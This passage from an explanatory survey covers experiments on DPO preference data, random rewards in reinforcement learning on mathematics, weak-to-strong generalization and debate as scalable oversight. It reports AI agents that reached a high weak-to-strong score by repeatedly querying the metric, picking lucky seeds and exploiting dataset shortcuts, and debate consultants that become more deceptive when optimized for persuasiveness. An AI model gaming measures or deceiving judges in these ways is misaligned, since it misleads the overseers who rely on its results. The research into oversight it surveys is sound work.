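In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 and collected five answers to each of about 41,600 prompts. A reward model ranked the answers. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of AlpacaEval that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

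| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | None | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

Using a much better rejected answer lowered the score by 2.9 points, while using a much worse chosen answer lowered it by 10.7. In another test, improving the chosen answers while keeping the quality gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers the same added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

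Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO is almost the same as SFT when the chosen answers are fixed and the model keeps writing new rejected answers as it trains. Early in training, the weight is close to 0.5 for every pair, so the downward push is an average of ∇ log π(l|x) over the model's own answers. That average is zero because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so the model cannot make everything it writes less likely. This leaves the upward push on the chosen answers and a mild penalty for drifting.

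The experiment matched the theory. SFT on the best answers scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and this form of DPO scored 37.6, so imitation alone could produce 23.1 of the 24.9 points DPO gained. This also helps explain why AI feedback added so little when the critic had written the demonstrations, since those pairs compared the teacher's fixed answers with the student's own.

Ordinary DPO, which uses the worst answers as the rejected ones, beat SFT more clearly on other tests. It scored 77.4 to SFT's 74.1 on following precise instructions, and 62.2 to SFT's 57.1 on truthfulness. The rejected answers were therefore more useful than the AlpacaEval scores alone suggest.

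SFT on the chosen answers also uses preference information, because in this experiment a reward model picked the best of the five. This control removes the contrast between the two answers but keeps the benefit of selection. Training on one of the five answers picked at random would remove both.

### Learning from two weak answers

A formula in the same paper suggests that DPO can also do something very different from imitation. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

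π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, this is π_w, so DPO is pure imitation. But when β is 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. An answer that the better source writes twice as often as the worse one becomes 1,024 times as likely relative to answers that both sources write equally often, even if it is rare in both. DPO can therefore exaggerate the difference between two sources and go beyond the better one.

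In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues tested whether this could improve a model using only answers that were no better than its own. In a simple experiment, they counted the sections with bold headings in the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which normally wrote 5.9.

| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
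| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

This design isolates the preference signal unusually well. Copying the chosen answers would reduce the number of sections, as the SFT run confirmed, so imitation cannot explain the increase. The second and third rows use the same kinds of answers and differ only in which one the label favours. The last row shows that DPO has almost no effect on the section count when the paired answers do not differ in it. The 81-section result is also a warning, because the model had learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

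The effect on general ability was much smaller but in the same direction. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed all answers by models that were about as good as the 3-billion-parameter Llama or better. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
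|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

In a further test, training the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller model raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain would mean little by itself, but the two controls make it more convincing.

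Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier, the student, that learns from two inaccurate teachers. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Because the better teacher is closer to the truth, the difference between them points partly in the right direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. Their other errors could still mislead the student, but the researchers prove that with enough input variables, most pairs of teachers help.

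### What DPO adds to open models

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the full Tülu 3 recipe, whose developers had published the model before and after DPO. The original pairs contained answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers replaced these pairs with answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and always labelled the 3B model's answer as better. The last column shows how the 3B model performed by itself.

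| Benchmark | Tülu 3 after SFT | After DPO, original pairs | After DPO, weak pairs | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 17.8 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 63.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 57.7 | 57.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.3 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 77.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
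| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 57.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 90.5 |
| Average of all 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 57.5 |

DPO with the original pairs raised the average by 5.8 points. AlpacaEval 2 and MATH account for half of the gain, while the BIG-Bench Hard score didn't change and the HumanEval score fell slightly. The weak pairs did just as well, although no strong model wrote or judged the answers. Having GPT-4o relabel them made little difference to the average, which was 62.9. Similarly, the average for OLMo 2 7B, another open model, rose from 50.0 after SFT to 54.8 with its developers' pairs and 55.0 with pairs from the two Qwen models.

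The name "weak pairs" is a little misleading, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen was about as good as Tülu on average and twice as good at MATH. Imitation may therefore have contributed to the MATH gain. IFEval is better evidence that the contrast helped, because Tülu improved by 7.3 points with chosen answers from a model that was 7.3 points worse than Tülu. Pairs from smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, support this. They raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 66.2.

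Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that Tülu's scores rose as the gap in quality between the paired answers grew to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Tülu got worse when they paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 14- or 32-billion one, even though both models' answers were much better than its own. Both answers became less likely during this training, so the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour.

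This result helps to reconcile the two studies. Both find that making the rejected answers worse has little effect once the gap is large enough, but they disagree about the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving them beyond the student's own level, while Pan and colleagues found a large benefit, much of it on AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, Pan and colleagues gained 2.5 points when they used the second-worst answers as the chosen ones, compared with 3.6 points when they used the best.

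The two mechanisms can also lead to nearly the same score. Starting from the same Tülu model, SFT on the best answers reached 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 in one study, and DPO on the weak pairs reached 36.1 in the other. Tülu's original pairs had both good answers and a large gap, so we can't tell which of the two was responsible for the rise from 12.2 to 32.8 after DPO.

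## Random rewards that raise mathematics scores

This case concerns rewards for correct answers, not preferences, but it is relevant because the researchers ran a control that preference studies seldom run. They replaced the training signal with random rewards, and a widely used language model still became much better at a standard mathematics test.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives each final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. They trained copies of it on the same questions with different rewards and tested each copy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which the original model solved 49.4%.

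| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer that puts something in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced 74% of the gain from the true reward. It is the only reward in the table that is pure noise, because the format reward teaches the model to present its answer properly, and an answer that matches a wrong label may still come from mostly sound reasoning.

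Other models responded differently. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all the non-random rewards. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models usually gained nothing from the format, incorrect and random rewards, and some got worse. The two OLMo models made large gains only with the true reward.

### Python that the model could not run

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior from pretraining that random rewards might have strengthened. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points, nearly half of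 the gain.

To test whether code was the cause, the untrained model was made to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using code helps only a model that does it well.

Writing code explains only part of the gains. When answers containing Python could no longer earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. Training with the true reward also affected code use differently, making it more common at first and then less common as the model got better at solving problems in words.

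### How clipping could favour old habits

A random reward shouldn't strengthen any habit on average. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If eight answers earn a point, each gets an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training makes the tokens in those eight answers more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. When the rewards are random, each token is equally likely to be pushed up or down, so the pushes should cancel out.

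Shao and colleagues argue that a safety feature called clipping upsets this balance. GRPO makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops them from changing the model too much. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. GRPO maximizes

min(R × A, clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where "clip" replaces any R below 0.8 with 0.8 and any R above 1.2 with 1.2. Once R exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still pushes the token down. Once R is below 0.8, only a positive advantage has an effect. Random rewards therefore tend to push tokens back into the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

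This range gives likely tokens more room to rise. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, before clipping pushed it down, whereas one with a probability of 0.02 only has to reach 0.024. Likely tokens can therefore become more likely, while unlikely ones tend to stay rare. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this would mean writing more code.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the average gain disappeared, although a few runs still improved a lot. They offered clipping as a conjecture in 2025 and made it their main explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026.

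In separate experiments, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that the model's performance stayed steady under random rewards when they trained it with RLOO or REBEL, two algorithms without clipping. Training with GRPO raised performance in one run and lowered it in another. They also used GRPO to train a policy on a simple choice between two equally good options, and the policy came to favour whichever option it had been more likely to pick at the start.

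Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weak evidence, because the ordinary signal averages zero under random rewards, while even a small bias from clipping can build up over hundreds of updates. The runs without clipping are more persuasive. Both teams saw scores rise in some of them, so clipping can't be necessary for the gains, though it may make them more consistent.

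Chen and colleagues think that what matters is how strong the model already is. If n of a group's G answers are correct, they calculate that random rewards cost the correct answers an average of

n(G − n) / G

in total advantage, compared with true rewards. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This helps to explain why training is steadier for strong models. But the same formula also gives the total advantage that true rewards would have provided, so the correct answers are left with an average of zero. It doesn't explain why scores should rise.

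Their experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. A strong Llama model, distilled from a more capable one, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Training then became unstable and the score collapsed.

### Memorized test questions

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have been trained on the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had them continue the text.

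| Model and test | Completed the question word for word | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, newer questions from LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |

A model can't infer the missing part of a question this often by reasoning, so this is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. Results from Shao and colleagues also fit this explanation. The random reward raised the model's score by 10.2 points on a 2024 school competition. On the 2025 competition, which was written after the model's training data ended, the format, incorrect and random rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

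Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. Only true rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorization explains the earlier gains. But long arithmetic expressions are very different from competition problems, so random rewards might have failed on them for other reasons.

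Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for the memorized answers inside the network. They used a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with a spurious reward, and measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As training with incorrect rewards continued, perplexity fell for the MATH-500 answers but rose for the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose.

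The researchers also copied internal signals from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the correct answers. The results suggest that the model retrieves an answer in layers 18 to 20 and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, the researchers could raise or lower performance on the memorized tests. They found no similar pattern in Llama.

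This is good evidence of a retrieval mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of the 21.4-point gain came from memory. Yan and colleagues treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have got some of those questions right for other reasons, such as using code more often.

### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards improved OLMo 2's performance on newly generated problems, an improvement that memorization can't explain. OLMo 2 was one of the model families that random rewards had failed to help in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Mao, Yu and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model can nearly do already.

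They compared two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B. The earlier one came from the end of general pretraining. The later one had also seen 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Both versions learned from the same stored answers, with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting score | Average gain, in points | Best final score |
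|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. This counts against the idea that random rewards work only because strong models write more correct answers, since both learners had the same answers.

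In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. They did 32 runs with the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and 32 without it. A version of OLMo 2 from later in mid-training started at 20.5% on real problems. With the instruction, its best run reached 68.5%. Without it, the score always stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction probably prompted the model to write the kind of reasoning it had learned earlier, and training happened to strengthen that reasoning in some runs.

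Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages, based on tests across OLMo 2's training. Early in pretraining, even true rewards barely help. Later, true rewards work but random ones still have little effect. Once mid-training begins, random rewards can also produce large gains.

The best runs give too high an estimate of how much random rewards raise scores. The rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but choosing the best of 32 runs by its test score uses that information. The average gains, which are much smaller, are a fairer measure.

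### Low baselines and the value of true rewards

Part of the original gain may come from testing the untrained model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and concluded that most had reported baselines that were too low. Shao and colleagues reported a score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the model scored 64.3% in the standardized tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Measured from that higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5 and the gain from true rewards from 29.1 to 14.2, while the model trained with the format reward scores slightly below it.

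This model's score depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only recovered that loss.

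A commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, objected that better testing might also raise the trained models' scores. The authors agreed that someone should test all the models the same way, but said they knew of no released versions of the trained ones. The corrected gains are therefore only rough estimates.

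The gap between true and random rewards on MATH-500 is 7.7 points whether the untrained model scored 49.4% or 64.3%. A rise in score doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. Still, the random-reward control doesn't show that true rewards are useless, because they had a clear advantage on the 2025 competition and were the only rewards that worked reliably on the random arithmetic.

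The accuracy of the reward also matters in other subjects. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions, avoiding Qwen2.5 because of the contamination. When the wrong option in the training questions was easy to rule out, the model could earn rewards despite poor reasoning, and it scored 39.9% after training. It scored 47.0% when the wrong option was tempting, although pure guessing would have earned the same reward in both cases.

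### Shuffling preference labels

The equivalent control for preferences is to keep every pair of answers but choose at random which one to label as better. The prompts, answers, training time and algorithm stay the same. If the system improves as much with random labels as with real ones, the judgements didn't cause the improvement. Like a zero reward on a fixed dataset, this control leaves the other sources of supervision in place.

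Shuffling the labels in DPO removes the contrast between good and bad answers. If a stronger model wrote one answer in each pair, shuffling also makes that answer the rejected one half the time, so the student no longer learns to imitate it. A fall in the score would therefore show that the labels mattered, but not whether they helped through contrast or by indicating which answers to imitate.

A separate reward model trained on shuffled labels may fit chance patterns in them, such as a slight preference for long answers, and then reward those patterns consistently. Shuffling the labels is therefore different from giving each answer a new random reward. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several different shuffles to average out the chance patterns.

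Tao and Li ran a partial version of this control by randomly reversing human labels until only 60.6% were still correct. That is equivalent to shuffling the labels on about 79% of the pairs, yet the student kept about 70% of the gain it made with the original labels. The remaining correct labels may have been enough to produce this gain, or much of it may have come from copying answers before DPO. Shuffling all the labels would help separate these explanations.

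Geng and colleagues came closer to a full control for one narrow trait, the number of sections in an answer. They trained a model on pairs in which both answers had three sections, so the labels carried no information about that trait. The training hardly changed how many sections the model wrote.

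## Weak supervisors and debate in scalable oversight experiments

Researchers can't measure how well scalable oversight works on tasks that nobody can check. As in sandwiching, they therefore use tasks with known answers and hide those answers from a weak supervisor, who has to train or judge a more capable system. They hope that a method that succeeds on these tasks will also work where nobody knows the answer.

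Two common experiments are weak-to-strong generalization, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one, and debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Both have produced large gains, but the weak supervisor was rarely the only source of help.

### The performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small pretrained model on correct labels and used it as the weak supervisor. It labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger pretrained model, the student, learned from those labels. Another copy of the larger model learned from correct labels, and its score served as the ceiling. The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

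PGR = (weak-supervised − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

In an image recognition test, for example, the weak supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The PGR is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. A student no better than its supervisor would have a PGR of zero, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 100%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks with two possible answers, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling with preference data from ChatGPT's training.

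| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | An added confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models, each a little larger than the last |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the chatbot answers |

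Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, although they were trained only to copy the supervisors' labels. Burns and colleagues think that a large model learns much of what the task requires during pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did.

The reward modelling result was the worst of the three, with about 90% of the gap remaining. It is also the most relevant to preference learning, because people who compare answers they don't fully understand are in the weak supervisor's position. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

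### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. For each example, the student trains towards a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.3 to "yes" and the student assigns 0.8. The loss rounds the student's 0.8 up to 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would have pulled the student down towards 0.3.

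With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But three quarters of each target came from the student's own predictions, which depended heavily on pretraining. The 80% is therefore better evidence of how much the student had learned in pretraining than of how much it learned from the weak labels.

The loss also used information about the correct answers, because it set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This suited the data because the researchers had balanced the two answers, in some cases by discarding examples with the more common label. If only 3 of the 32 examples in a batch were really "yes", the same rule would round at least 13 answers the wrong way. Burns and colleagues report that the rule made little difference in most settings but a significant difference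 in a few. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the proportion from the weak supervisor's predictions, which would remove the need for this information about the correct answers.

### Pretraining leakage

The student models were also pretrained on a great deal of human writing. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. One language task consists of simple science questions, and the pretraining data very probably included similar questions with answers. The data also included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. The pretraining data for a future superhuman model may contain no comparable examples of anyone doing the task well.

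Leakage can inflate the PGR because the measure starts from the supervisor's score, which the student might beat without any supervisor. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, which gives a PGR of 60%. If the student model scores 70% from a prompt describing the task, before training on the weak labels, those labels added only 2 points.

Researchers can test for this by prompting the student without giving it any labels. Burns and colleagues did so for chess, and some students with much weaker supervisors scored lower than they had before training on any puzzles. On seven language tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as with full training on correct labels, so their knowledge was easy to bring out.

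The image experiment was designed as a stricter test, using students that had never seen the task performed. The students were built on DINO, a family of networks trained on images without labels. They recovered 58% of the gap with a smaller DINO network and 41.5% with a better one. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore occur without this kind of leakage, though the experiment doesn't show how much leakage contributed to the language results.

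Some kind of pretraining may be necessary. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on earlier proofs that a student can fail when it starts from random parameters. They prove that a student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has brought it close enough to a good solution. Its improvement then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias. An experiment can remove human examples of the task from pretraining, but the student still needs prior knowledge.

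Some of the gain on reward modelling came from a training step that used no preference labels. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to reproduce all the chatbot answers in the comparison data, whether or not people had preferred them. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. However, people or stronger models may have written some of the answers, so the student could have learned from them as demonstrations. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the test with answers from weaker models only.

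### True labels in tuning and stopping

A student often improves at first and then gets worse as it starts to copy its supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, on theoretical grounds, against training the student for too long. But identifying exactly when the student performs best requires true labels.

Burns and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. On the language tasks, stopping at the best true score raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with choosing the stopping point from weak labels. On reward modelling, it added about 5 points. They called stopping this way "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method, but they checked their methods against true labels many times during development. To limit the effect, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the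 language tasks until the methods were ready.

Repeated checking can inflate a score even if no true label enters the training data. Suppose researchers test 20 equally good versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 questions. If luck affects each version independently, the best score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 10 points, that adds about 27 points to the PGR. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the method on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

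A recent experiment shows that frequent scoring can produce large gains that are hard to interpret. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

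The agents had no direct access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Some used these scores to pick lucky random seeds. In a mathematics task, they discovered that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In a programming task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. These shortcuts work without a weak supervisor or any knowledge in the student, so a high PGR is not always evidence of weak-to-strong generalization.

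Wen and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts by developing methods only on the preference data and then testing two of them on mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both after the researchers retuned its settings, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one method, which had a PGR of 78%, on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to bring out what the larger model knew, so the result doesn't prove that the method can't work at scale. But the 97% is a poor forecast of what developers would gain on a new model and dataset.

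Two other results make the extrapolation to superhuman systems look harder. A human supervisor would learn from problems that people can check, then have to label different, harder ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) simulates such a change with damaged images, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of damage. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a chatbot trained with a weaker model's help gained less when the difference in size between the two models was larger. The gap between people and a superhuman system could be much larger than any in these experiments.

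### Judges who cannot see the text

Debate is meant to make the judge's task easier, like dividing books into passages in the book summaries project. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo could read the story, and each argued for a different answer over three rounds.

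The debaters could also quote the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched the text, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. The judge couldn't read the story but could therefore be sure that these quotations came from it.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with two baselines. In one, the judge answered without help. In the other, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The researchers assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Consultants had the same quotation tool as debaters.

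| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With access to the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% |

The last figure for people comes from an earlier test of the same kind of question, and Khan and colleagues expect people to do at least as well on their questions. On a larger set of questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one that could read the story.

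### Arguments and verified quotations

Khan and colleagues also let the models use only quotations or only arguments, to find out what the quotations contributed. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. The same was true in consultancy.

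Verified quotations therefore helped the judge more than the arguments did. But they don't explain the whole benefit of debate, since the judge scored only 54% with a consultant who could also quote the story. In a debate, one side is always looking for passages that support the correct answer, which a consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no reason to mention. The gain seems to come largely from combining reliable evidence with an opponent who will search for it. When human judges chose wrongly in debates, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had picked poor quotations.

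The experiment also shows that the same preference signal can help or hurt judges' accuracy. The researchers used best-of-n selection, as in WebGPT. Another model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive of 16 arguments. Choosing more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debate, where the presence of an opponent meant that optimizing for the judge's approval favoured the truth. It made them less accurate in consultancy, where there was no opponent and the same optimization favoured better deception.

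Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, however, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant is therefore right only 50% of the time. Comparing debate with a judge who gets no help is more informative, but in the story experiment even that comparison doesn't separate the effect of better judgement from the effect of access to hidden information.

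In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues separated the two by using nine tasks. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters.

When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with no help. Giving the judge the article worked better still. The table shows the results for the five text tasks in which nothing was hidden.

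| Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest judge | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The two middle rows are the best guide to scalable oversight, because their judges were weaker than the debaters but could follow them. Those rows suggest that debate has a small benefit at most. Much of the gain in the story experiment therefore probably came from giving the judge hidden information.

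Kenton and colleagues also tried versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges believed such a consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers, although they also rejected more correct ones. Noticing wrong answers is an advantage for training, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

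### From test tasks to unjudgeable ones

On a task that nobody can judge, several of these sources of help would be missing. A weak-to-strong student might have no human examples of the skill in its pretraining data, and its developers would have no true labels for choosing settings or deciding when to stop training. In a debate about whether a new scientific theory is correct, no existing text would contain the answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story.

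The debaters' earlier training on human feedback was a less obvious source of help. Such training encourages honesty, and the debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this tendency by choosing plausible wrong answers and adjusting the prompts. It is still unclear how well debate would work with a model that was trying to deceive the judge.

Researchers in both fields reply that their experiments are analogies, and that they can remove the differences from the real problem one by one. Burns and colleagues list the differences that remain and ask others to remove them. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates on other subjects could rely on trusted publications, simulations or experimental data instead of quotations from a story. This plan is reasonable, and recent experiments have carried out parts of it.

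In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the hidden text and used a fairer baseline. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the problem and the solution in both conditions. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect solutions.

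The critic raised this score by between 7 and 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique provided almost all the benefit. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Their proposed check on whether a critic is good enough also requires true labels, so developers would have to run it on easier tasks and hope that the result carried over.

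In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before and after a debate, again without a hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve after consultancy. The percentages suggest 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it leaves people with reliable ones.

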